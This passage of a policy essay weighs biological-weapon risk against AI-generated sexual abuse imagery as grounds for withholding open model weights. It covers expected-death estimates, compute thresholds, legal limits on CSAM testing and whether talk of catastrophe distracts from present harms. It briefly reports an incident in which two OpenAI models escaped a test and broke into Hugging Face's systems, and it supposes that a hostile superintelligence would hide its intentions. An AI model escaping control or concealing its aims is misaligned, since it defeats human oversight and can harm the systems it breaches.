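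Biological warnings did not stop the release of open language models, which is the larger problem for the premise. Since Gopal and colleagues warned of biological risk in 2023, OpenAI has released gpt-oss and Chinese companies have released much stronger models. One of these, Kimi K3, came out more than a year after Anthropic added special biological protections to Claude Opus 4.

Many of these developers may never have measured the danger well. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open releases, including Google's Gemma models, for relying on tests of whether the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's worst-case experiment was therefore unusual among language-model companies.

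It is also hard to argue that biological risk is what keeps closed models closed. Anthropic kept the weights of its earlier models private too, including those it released before it saw any need for the stronger biological protections. A company that sells access to its models has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, regardless of biological risk.

### How far the premise holds

The table covers biological weapons and sexual material in each case. For the European code, it describes the final text.

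| Case | Harm | Named | Measured before release | Able to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order (2023) and NTIA report (2024) | Biological | Yes, in the definition of the models of concern | The order commissioned studies | Only through a further rule |
| | Sexual | Yes, but outside that definition | NTIA reviewed harm from models already released | No, image models were too small |
| EU code (2025) | Biological | Yes, on the fixed list | Required of signatories | Yes |
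| | Sexual | Yes, as an example to consider | Only if the company lists it | Only if the company lists it |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | Biological | Yes | Yes, after worst-case training | Probably |
| | Sexual | Yes | Text only, in the unmodified models | No sign of it |
| Industry letter (2026) | Biological | No | No tests proposed | No |
| | Sexual | No | No tests proposed | No |
| Amodei's reply (2026) | Biological | Yes | He proposes mandatory tests | Presumably |
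| | Sexual | No | No tests proposed | No |

No finding about either harm kept a model's weights private in any of the five cases. But biological risk had a recognised way to do so, which sexual imagery mostly lacked: a place in the definition, a compulsory assessment, or a danger level that a model must not reach. That supports a limited version of the premise. Biological weapons have been a leading reason people give for being ready to withhold weights, although hacking is now at least as prominent, but there is seldom evidence that they decided a release.

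The cases also lean towards language models, for which biology is the greater concern. Image and video generators are a more direct test of how developers weighed abuse, because people were using those products for it. A few of their makers filtered or tested for sexual content and still published the weights.

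## Does the size of the worst case justify the ranking?

The possible death toll is a good reason to take biological risk seriously before any attack has happened. According to published estimates, an open model that helped amateurs make biological weapons would cause thousands of expected deaths a year or more. But nobody can check the probabilities behind those estimates, and even a very large expected toll would not justify neglecting image abuse.

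### A small chance of a very large number

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. For a pandemic, the expected deaths each year are p × D, where p is the extra chance of a pandemic that year and D is the number of people it would kill.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered language models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He was writing after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help would-be attackers. He estimated that publishing such models' weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping the models closed and well protected.

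Most of Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he takes to have killed about 30 million people. He thought that open models of this kind would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 points. Greenblatt does not show how he got from the increase in probability to the number of deaths. Some of the gap may come from pandemics worse than COVID-19, since he stresses that a few extreme events account for much of the average.

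| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Expected deaths a year, if it would kill 30 million |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 |

If two people disagree only about whether the added chance of a pandemic is one in 10,000 or one in 100, their estimates of expected deaths will differ by a factor of 100. These estimates depend just as much on the assumed size of the pandemic.

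*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a more detailed estimate for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti multiplied the number of people with various levels of education by the shares who could make a virus, would get past the authorities and would try in a given year, then by the chance of an epidemic and the deaths that would follow. He estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%.

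In this scenario expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a plausible range of 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 is the median of many simulations. Multiplying Righetti's 1.05% by his average toll of 2.5 million gives a higher figure, about 26,000, because an average, unlike a median, takes full account of rare, enormous epidemics. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median estimate of 8,000.

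Much of the uncertainty in his model comes from not knowing how many trained biologists would want to start an epidemic or how deadly the worst epidemics would be. No test of a language model can settle either question. No one has shown that current models meet his condition, either.

A larger survey gave similar probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts and 22 top forecasters of the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting exam. Righetti co-wrote the full study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), so the agreement is not wholly independent.

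The experts also estimated the risk if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. They put it at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if frontier models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks and companies had to screen DNA orders. The difference supports the case for keeping weights private, although it doesn't separate the effect of closed weights from that of the other measures.

### Why Greenblatt does not campaign against release

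Greenblatt does not want people who worry about the largest risks from AI to campaign against releasing such models, even though his estimate seems to support a ban and he thinks a company that released one would be acting aggressively.

He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged across the outcomes he considers possible. He thinks open weights reduce that danger a little, because safety researchers outside the big companies can study the models and the public can see what AI can do. The hundred thousand deaths he expects from biological weapons each year equal about one in 80,000 of the world's population. If open release reduced the share of humanity he expects AI to kill by even that much, it would offset a year of those deaths.

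He is uncomfortable with this result. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and says he will not campaign for release either. Opposing open models also loses political support because they are popular. He would rather press companies to keep their existing safety commitments, remove virology from open models' training data and support screening of DNA orders. He would probably think release harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help design new biological weapons.

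The benefit Greenblatt describes may be small. One reader replied that safety researchers mostly use small open models, so publishing the largest ones adds little to their work. Greenblatt himself says the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

Greenblatt's reasoning also creates a difficulty for anyone who ranks harms only by size. If a pandemic ranks above image abuse, an AI takeover ranks above a pandemic by the same calculation, and for Greenblatt the risk of takeover favours tolerating the release. Someone who finds this too speculative needs a reason to trust the biological estimate more. They could point out that researchers have measured parts of the biological risk, but they would then be ranking harms by evidence, which puts image abuse first.

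### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing advanced open models, gives this as one reason current rules do not fit such models.

A mistaken release does more harm if it can't be reversed. Suppose a model adds 30,000 expected deaths a year and researchers discover the danger after one year. If the model were closed, its developer could withdraw it then, after 30,000 expected deaths. An open model would remain available until better defences made it less useful to attackers. If that happened five years after release, the total would be 150,000 expected deaths. Governments would have some options in the meantime. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if officials apply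 them at the right points.

Holding a model back also deprives people of its benefits, so the delay makes sense only if someone uses it to learn something. A year without an attack would reveal almost nothing, so the evidence would have to come from trials and tests. Some delay already exists because open models lag behind closed ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a gap of 6 to 18 months gives people time to monitor new capabilities while still allowing useful open models.

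If the permanence of an open release is a reason to test a language model thoroughly for biological risks before publishing it, it is also a reason to test an image or video generator thoroughly. The case for testing these generators is in one respect easier to make, because their misuse is already documented.

### Would a smaller attack come first?

The argument from permanence rests on the assumption that the most dangerous models will already be public by the time anyone has proof. Scott Alexander doubts this in his Astral Codex Ten essay on open weights. He thinks governments rarely pay to prevent a disaster but react strongly, often too strongly, after a small one. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19, and an incident in July 2026 in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

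Alexander argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and among the attacks on Wikipedia's list by non-state groups, the median death toll is zero. The first attack with real help from AI might therefore kill two people with anthrax sent through the post. He predicts that the government would then panic and ban open weights, long before anyone could wipe out a town.

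So he stays neutral about open weights and would save political effort for preventing AI takeover. He expects no warning of a takeover because a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win.

Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attack while models are only slightly dangerous. Suppose that small attacks would happen once every five years on average, and that models took two years to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no small attack to serve as a warning in that time would be e^(−2/5), or about 67%. Alexander replies that better tools would also encourage more people to try, and that hacking would alarm governments anyway. Both replies are plausible, but neither is certain enough to rely on when the result could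 be a pandemic.

People would also have to act quickly on a warning. A ban would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation, so Alexander's argument works only if those models are still fairly weak. And investigators might not realise that AI had helped.

### What image abuse suggests about that prediction

Alexander does not ask how governments responded to abuse from image models, although their response is a partial check on his prediction.

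The smaller incidents did come first with image models. Governments responded with laws against abusive images and against generators made to produce child abuse images, but these laws left developers free to publish general-purpose image models. Lambert writes that image generators are "well past the first red line", meaning that anyone can easily use open models to make non-consensual deepfakes, but he still opposes a general ban on open models.

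Even a great deal of recorded harm does not seem to lead governments automatically to restrict open weights. But this inference rests on one kind of harm, and a biological attack could easily turn out differently. Image abuse built up through many private cases, whereas Alexander's examples were sudden public shocks. Deaths from a deliberately spread disease would also frighten people who never expect to appear in a deepfake. The image case is therefore better evidence that governments don't respond to accumulating harm than that they wouldn't respond to terror.

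Advanced language models provide a more recent test, and its result is still unclear. In July, Lambert (2026) warned in *6 months to live for open models* that open models faced their most serious political threat so far. By November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

The Hugging Face incident shows another weakness in the prediction, because the models that broke in were OpenAI's and were running in an OpenAI test. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help investigate and contain the breach. Supporters of open weights could cite the incident as readily as their opponents. A small biological attack might be just as ambiguous, especially if the attacker had used several tools.

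### Probabilities without a track record

People can make the calculation favour biology or not by choosing a high or low probability. If a pandemic would kill 30 million people, an added chance of one in a million a year gives 30 expected deaths a year, while one in a hundred gives 300,000. There are no past AI-assisted pandemics to show which probability is closer to the truth.

Expert opinion still leaves a wide range of estimates. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that skilled forecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, while specialists put it at 1%. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave even odds of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No outcome could prove a single forecast of even odds wrong, and such attacks are too rare for anyone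 to check accuracy across many forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows that forecasts can err in both directions. Most participants thought AI would not match the best virologists on the exam until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. But they may have overestimated the consequences, because the laboratory trial that summer used models of about that standard and found little benefit to novices.

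A developer who publishes a model is acting as if the danger were low enough, even if no one has estimated the probability. Working backwards from a limit on expected deaths can help. To keep expected deaths below 1,000 a year, the added annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million would have to be less than one in 30,000. Someone who wants to publish can then explain why they believe the risk is that low. The laboratory trial was too imprecise to justify that belief on its own.

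The same reply could be made about almost any technology, since almost any could contribute to some imaginable catastrophe with a chance of one in 30,000. Biological risk has more evidence behind it than a merely imaginable catastrophe does, although researchers have tested only the early steps. That evidence justifies precautions and further trials, but not treating the figure of 100,000 deaths a year as a finding.

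### Comparing deaths with sexual abuse

Even with reliable probabilities, ranking these harms would still require comparing deaths with sexual abuse. Philosophers call two things incommensurable when they have no common measure. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a stricter definition, under which neither thing is better than the other and they are not equally good.

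A standard test of whether two options are exactly equal is to improve one slightly. Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, with neither seeming better. If the two were exactly equal, a small rise in the lawyer's pay would settle the choice, but it does not seem to. The same could be true here. If a certain risk of a pandemic and a certain amount of image abuse seemed equally bad, one more victim on either side would probably not settle which was worse.

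Some philosophers answer that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases. Ruth Chang argues instead that such things can be "on a par", which still allows comparison. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so the two arts must be at least partly comparable. By the same reasoning, pandemics and fake nudes are comparable harms, because nearly everyone would judge a pandemic that kills millions worse than a single fake nude. The hard cases fall between these extremes, and how wide a range they cover depends on the probability of the pandemic.

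The ranking depends on how many pandemic deaths we expect. UNICEF's survey implies at least 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes a year in 11 countries. If we expect 300,000 pandemic deaths a year, there would be four such children for each death. At 30,000 there would be 40, and at 3,000 there would be 400. Few people would rank the abuse higher at four to one, but many might at 400 to one. The comparison is crude, because people made some of those images with closed models, the cases vary greatly in severity, and the count omits other countries and adult victims.

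Health researchers have a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year, which represents one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2025) used it in *Global, regional and national burden of childhood sexual abuse and bullying*, a study of adolescents and young adults. For 2021 they attributed only 187 deaths to childhood sexual abuse and bullying, but 3.69 million lost years of healthy life. Their figures are not about AI images, and the unit measures only damage to health, which leaves out much of what is wrong with abuse. Still, the figures show that a count of deaths would badly understate the harm of abuse, so any comparison in expected deaths is biased towards ranking biological catastrophes as worse.

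### The claims of individual victims

Some philosophers object to adding up harms across people at all. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) describes a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a hundred million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but each person would gain only a tiny reduction in risk, while each patient would gain a near-certain chance of survival. Curran defends the view that the tiny claims cannot add up to outweigh the patients' claims, just as sparing any number of train passengers a delay could not justify running over a man on the track.

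Individual risk differs greatly here too. Spread over the world's population, 30,000 expected deaths a year is an annual risk of about one in 270,000 for each person. In some of the countries UNICEF surveyed, one child in 25 had been the subject of a sexual deepfake in the past year. Even if open models were used to make only a small share of those deepfakes, these children would have a much stronger individual complaint than a person facing the one-in-270,000 risk.

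Francis (2024) replies in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* with a case in which we can either stop a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers or save one Californian, Ted, from certain death. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so a rule based only on each person's chances would have us save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis thinks this is plainly wrong. Small risks of death must therefore count against certain death, and enough of them can outweigh it.

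Francis applies this even when there is only a small chance that anyone will die, as with a pandemic. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, so the victims' stronger individual claims do not automatically take priority. But Francis's examples involve known odds, and nobody knows the odds of an AI-assisted pandemic.

Most future victims of image abuse are also unidentified when a developer publishes a model, so they are more like the New Yorkers than like Ted. The exceptions are people whose likenesses offenders already use, such as the survivor the IWF calls Olivia. Johann Frick, one of the philosophers Francis criticises, treats individual complaints as one part of morality and total well-being as another. On that view, a developer could decide that preventing a pandemic matters more and still owe Olivia an explanation of what it did to protect her.

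### Why one priority need not exclude the other

People rank risks to decide what to do first when they cannot do everything. Defenders of the ranking can fairly say that legislators have little time, companies have limited safety staff, and campaigners cannot use the same influence twice. Greenblatt and Alexander both reason this way when they decline to fight open weights. If one team had to choose between preventing a pandemic and preventing deepfakes, the size of the worst case would be a strong reason to work on the pandemic.

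But the two harms seldom compete so directly. A company that makes only video generators has no biological tests to give up, and filtering sexual images out of its training data would not weaken anyone else's defences against disease. The drafters of the European code could have added CSAM to the compulsory list without removing biological weapons. OpenAI's worst-case biological tests of gpt-oss did not weaken safeguards on image generators at Alibaba or Stability AI.

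## What explains the difference, apart from severity?

Developers could have tested image generators for abuse without running fewer biological tests, so severity alone cannot explain why so few did. Good evidence supports two other explanations. Governments wrote their rules around models that are expensive to train, and image generators are cheap to train. It can also be a crime to test a model for CSAM, which is usually not true of testing for biological knowledge.

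The fact that police and hotlines already dealt with abuse imagery explains less of the difference than it seems to. AI companies influenced which risks were given priority, but there is little evidence that anyone discounted image abuse because most of its victims are women and girls. Experiments have given little support to the popular idea that talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms.

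### Rules built around expensive models

In late 2023 some policymakers wanted to require developers to get a licence for any model that took a great deal of computing to train. Bommasani and colleagues called such proposals "mismatched" to CSAM and NCII, because the image models used to make this material take far less computing to train. A licensing system could work as intended and still cover none of those models.

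They argued against licensing but were open to other measures against image abuse. They thought governments could often act more effectively after a model's release. For biology, they suggested screening customers who order DNA. For image abuse, they left open whether rules would work better on platforms such as Civitai and on social media, and they suggested more resources for organisations like NCMEC. They also favoured open models and worried that licences would burden the developers of those models most, but anyone can check their claim about computing.

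### How much computing Stable Diffusion took

The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that developed the model, reports that training the first version took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. This must be the total for all 256 chips, or about 24 days of training, because 150,000 hours on each chip would have taken 17 years. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* gives that price as an estimate from Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI at the time.

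Regulators count arithmetic operations instead of hours. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI models, explains the conversion. One multiplies the chip time by the chip's top speed, and then by the share of that speed that large training runs usually achieve, which is 30–50%. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so the total is roughly:

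150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × (0.3 to 0.5) ≈ 5 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^22 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10^26. Training Stable Diffusion took between 1/200 and 1/120 as many operations as the European threshold, and between 1/2,000 and 1/1,200 as many as the American one. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been about 1/60 of the European threshold.

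Later image generators were not much closer to the European threshold. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a survey of the largest models, had found none above it by mid-2025. The DALL-E 2 figure below comes from applying the same formula to Mostaque's guess that OpenAI needed about a million chip-hours. The figures for the other models come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Operations in training | Compared with 10^25 |
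|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 5–8 × 10^22 | 120–200 times below |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Under 10^23 | More than 100 times below |
| DALL-E 2 | 3–6 × 10^23 | 18–30 times below |
| Movie Gen (Meta's video generator) | Slightly under 10^25 | Just below |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly 4 times above |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 times above |

The arithmetic explains why these rules missed the image generators, but not why officials chose such rules. They could have made an exception, as the American order did for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reporting threshold for those models was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Officials were therefore willing to include fairly small models when they had a particular danger in mind, and in 2023 that danger was biological.

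A similar exception for images would have been awkward. Stable Diffusion was slightly below even 10^23, and a threshold low enough to include it would have covered any image model that cost a few hundred thousand dollars to train, most of them presumably harmless. That is a good reason not to license image generators by computing power, but a government can still require tests for image generators as a kind of product, whatever their size.

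The thresholds also don't explain which dangers companies chose to test for on their own, such as biology in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

### When one product does everything

The mismatch argument is weaker for general products that write, draw and make videos. A threshold of 10^25 would cover GPT-4o, which can also produce pictures, and Grok-3, an earlier model behind the chatbot that people used to undress women in photographs. It might still miss a smaller, separate image model that a company attaches to its chatbot.

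Video generators are also getting larger. Epoch AI guessed from video quality and company resources that two closed models, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, had probably been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's list includes none of the open video generators that researchers found over-represented in sexual communities.

The IWF reports that making abuse imagery used to take several programs and some technical skill, while a single application can now do it with little effort. But it also found that people who make AI CSAM still prefer open systems. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, likewise write that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models. Their paper, *Position*, is about how the law obstructs safety work.

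The 2023 argument therefore still holds for the models behind most recorded AI CSAM. It would no longer hold if developers published the weights of very large general models that could also make convincing pictures and videos.

### A crime with its own police

CSAM was illegal long before anyone could make it with AI. In England, according to Mai and colleagues, the main offence is in a 1978 act, whose term "pseudo-photograph" also covers realistic AI images. A 2009 act covers cartoons and other unrealistic pictures, and a 2015 act covers manuals for making CSAM. American law was less complete. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that wholly synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child, and Congress responded the next year by clarifying that obscene ones are illegal.

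When Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022, there were also specialist police, hotlines, and software for recognising known images. A legislator could reasonably have concluded that the problem was enforcement. The EU code's drafters similarly argued that such harms arise mostly in finished products, which other businesses should be responsible for.

If this were the main explanation, adult NCII should have influenced release rules more than CSAM did, because there was much less enforcement to rely on. Until 2025, creating such images of adults was not an offence in England, and sharing them was not a federal crime in the United States. But the NTIA report and the EU code grouped the two harms together, and neither harm had much effect on which models anyone could publish.

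Biological weapons are a problem for this explanation too. An international treaty has banned them since 1975, and security agencies look for people who try to make them. Governments still considered controls on models, so officials can want to regulate a tool even when the harmful act is already a crime.

The more relevant difference is when enforcement can help. Hotlines and police usually find an abuse image after someone has made it, and removing it still helps the victim somewhat. Catching the person who started an epidemic would not stop the disease. This difference depends partly on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can undo it.

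The existing system also had a gap that was easy to overlook because so many organisations were responsible for abuse images. Hardly any of them could examine an AI model before its release. Kale and colleagues point out that American hotlines are allowed to hold and examine CSAM but not to test whether a model can produce it. Police are allowed to run such tests but may lack the money or expertise.

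### Tests that would be crimes

An expert can test a language model's knowledge of biology by asking it questions and judging the answers, without anyone making a pathogen. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial did laboratory work, but with a harmless substitute for a virus. With an image generator, the dangerous output is the picture itself, so a tester who finds that a model can make CSAM has produced CSAM in the process.

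Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do, mainly under American law.

| | Public | AI developers | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Use digital fingerprints of known images | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on CSAM | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

American federal law has no exemption for people who test models in good faith. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that some states, such as Arkansas, allow testing under their own laws, but these laws don't protect testers from federal prosecution. Britain has created a defence for authorised testers, though it was not yet in operation when Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

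Developers who do not test their models may also face legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can face criminal liability for CSAM that other people make with their models. A cautious lawyer could therefore worry about both testing a model and releasing it untested.

There is direct evidence that the law discourages testing. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team would do more testing if they could, but they don't because it is so unclear which parts are legally risky. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, said that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders have no such limits. According to Kale and colleagues, developers say they either test for something legal that resembles CSAM or avoid such tests entirely.

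The law does not stop all testing. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, although the company had not explained how. Meta, Microsoft and Civitai were among the companies that committed in 2024 to Thorn's safety principles, which include such testing. Few companies discuss this testing in public, possibly because they fear prosecution, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it they do.

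Congress could remove much of the risk with a narrow exemption. Pfefferkorn said some people in Washington object that this would help big technology companies, which they would rather punish. A more practical worry is that offenders could pose as safety testers, so she suggested limiting the exemption to companies' employees and contractors.

### What researchers can learn from eyeglasses

Researchers who cannot test for CSAM use legal stand-ins. Kale and colleagues tested whether a model can combine two things it has only seen separately, which matters because developers might hope to prevent CSAM by removing one of the two from the training data. They trained a model on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none that showed both. The model could still draw blonde people wearing glasses.

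Another team tried removing one of the two. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that her group had filtered out about 94% of the images of children from a model's training data, but the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. Both results suggest that partially cleaning the training data is not enough.

But Mai and colleagues warn that results from stand-ins such as glasses may not carry over to abuse material. A model might represent the real material differently, and offenders may customise their models in ways that researchers have not simulated. Biological researchers have a similar problem, since growing harmless cells in a supervised laboratory differs from making a weapon in secret, but they can get much closer to the real task.

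In the November 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) described how the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford researchers removed text about biological hazards from a language model's training data. This made the model about ten times as resistant to attempts to put the dangerous knowledge back. In the United States, nobody outside the police could lawfully run the equivalent experiment on CSAM and check the result directly, so researchers who want to show that a safeguard for open models works likely have a good reason to choose biology.

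These legal barriers explain much of the shortage of CSAM measurements, but image developers also left undone some things that the law didn't prevent. A developer may check its training data against fingerprints of known abuse images, and it doesn't need CSAM to filter out adult pornography or to test whether a model generates nude adults. Researchers have tested commercial products for adult nudity. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, they asked 155 face-swapping services to put faces on nude images, and 70% did so.

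Developers may also demand more evidence of image abuse than of biological danger. Kale and colleagues, writing about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), suggest that companies may want robust evidence of misuse against children before making it a priority. Such evidence is hard to collect. Anthropic, by contrast, added its biological safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out a danger. If companies treated the two harms alike, being unable to test an image generator would be a reason to be more cautious about publishing it.

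### Who decided which risks came first?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe often say that powerful organisations chose it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Such plans could have this effect without anyone intending it.

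The best-documented explanation is the influence of AI companies. The European code's drafters cited companies' existing safety frameworks as one reason for moving CSAM and NCII off the core list. AI developers also helped decide which danger researchers would measure well, because their industry body helped fund and design the laboratory trial with novices.

The companies' motives are much less clear. The simplest explanation for the content of their frameworks is that OpenAI and Anthropic are best known for language models, so they naturally ask what people could do with text and computer code. They could overlook images without any hidden motive, although OpenAI has made image generators too. They may instead stress catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful, or because strict rules would hurt competitors that publish their weights.

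Both Biden's order and the 2026 one also gave security agencies formal roles. People in such agencies spend their careers on weapons, espionage and hacking, which probably affected what they looked for. But the orders show only who received the work, not whether the officials would have done it differently with another background.

The evidence that charitable funders had an influence is weaker still. Donors who worry about catastrophe have paid for much research and policy work on AI. A grant shows what the donor cares about, and it may help some researchers to be heard. To show that a grant changed a rule or a release, someone would need a draft that a grantee altered or an official's account of the decision, and there is little public evidence of that kind.

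Experts may also have reached their priorities independently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts from various countries each chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most popular choice, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the experts left out even the most popular choice, which is hard to reconcile with everyone having adopted a single agenda. The survey cannot show how much the experts had influenced one another.

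### Most of the victims are women and girls

The people who make decisions about AI could die in a pandemic, but few of them expect to appear in a sexual deepfake. Girls appear in almost all the AI CSAM for which the IWF recorded the child's sex, and according to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, the vast majority of NCII depicts women and girls. The targets are also increasingly ordinary people. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the website 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets of fake nudes were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

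Perhaps decision-makers took the abuse less seriously for this reason. That is plausible, and it fits the slow progress of laws on adult NCII. But those laws also raised difficult questions about free speech and consent, which could have delayed them whoever the victims were.

The treatment of CSAM fits the conjecture less well. Most of the children in AI CSAM are girls, and few causes have more political support. Mithani notes that a bill requiring companies to keep reports of CSAM for longer passed the US Senate unanimously and the House without a recorded vote, and became law in May 2024. Indifference to girls in general would not explain why politicians acted readily on reports and images but did so little about the release of models. Better evidence would have to come from the people who made the decisions, for example in minutes that record their reasons for putting image abuse aside.

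### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, describes a similar complaint in the *Washington Post* from critics who thought that people worried about AI catastrophe had become fixated on one danger and neglected many others.

This is partly a claim about psychology, and researchers have tested it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, the participants came from the United States and Britain. They read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or praised its benefits, and then answered questions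 about their concerns.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, so worrying more about one danger does not seem to make people worry less about another. In all three experiments, people still worried much more about the immediate harms.

The experiments have limits. Participants read a few headlines once, rather than years of news coverage, and the immediate harms in the study were social problems such as bias, not sexual imagery in particular. More importantly, participants did not have to prioritize one risk over another. The public can worry about many risks at once, but legislators have limited time and companies have limited testers. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

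Later research supports the result but does not repeat the experiment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The study measured which messages motivate people, not whether one worry displaces another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) still relies on Hoes and Gilardi alone for the finding. It concludes that their results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

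Given these results, low public concern is a poor explanation for why rules about releasing models give image abuse so little weight. Politicians who followed public opinion would have put harm to children near the top of their priorities, and some did. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a report in which Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The Lords listed child sexual exploitation material among the near-term security risks, alongside cyberattacks and terrorist content.

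### The reply from people accused of neglect

People who work on catastrophic risks can fairly say that those who make the charge often mistake correlation for causation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point about one version of the charge, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It suggests that ChatGPT may instead have brought the interest and money, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It also observes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms when their brands are at stake.

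They can add that concern about one danger from AI often helps with another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues this from Hoes and Gilardi's results. For example, testing what a model can do after someone has modified it would help against both biological misuse and deepfakes.

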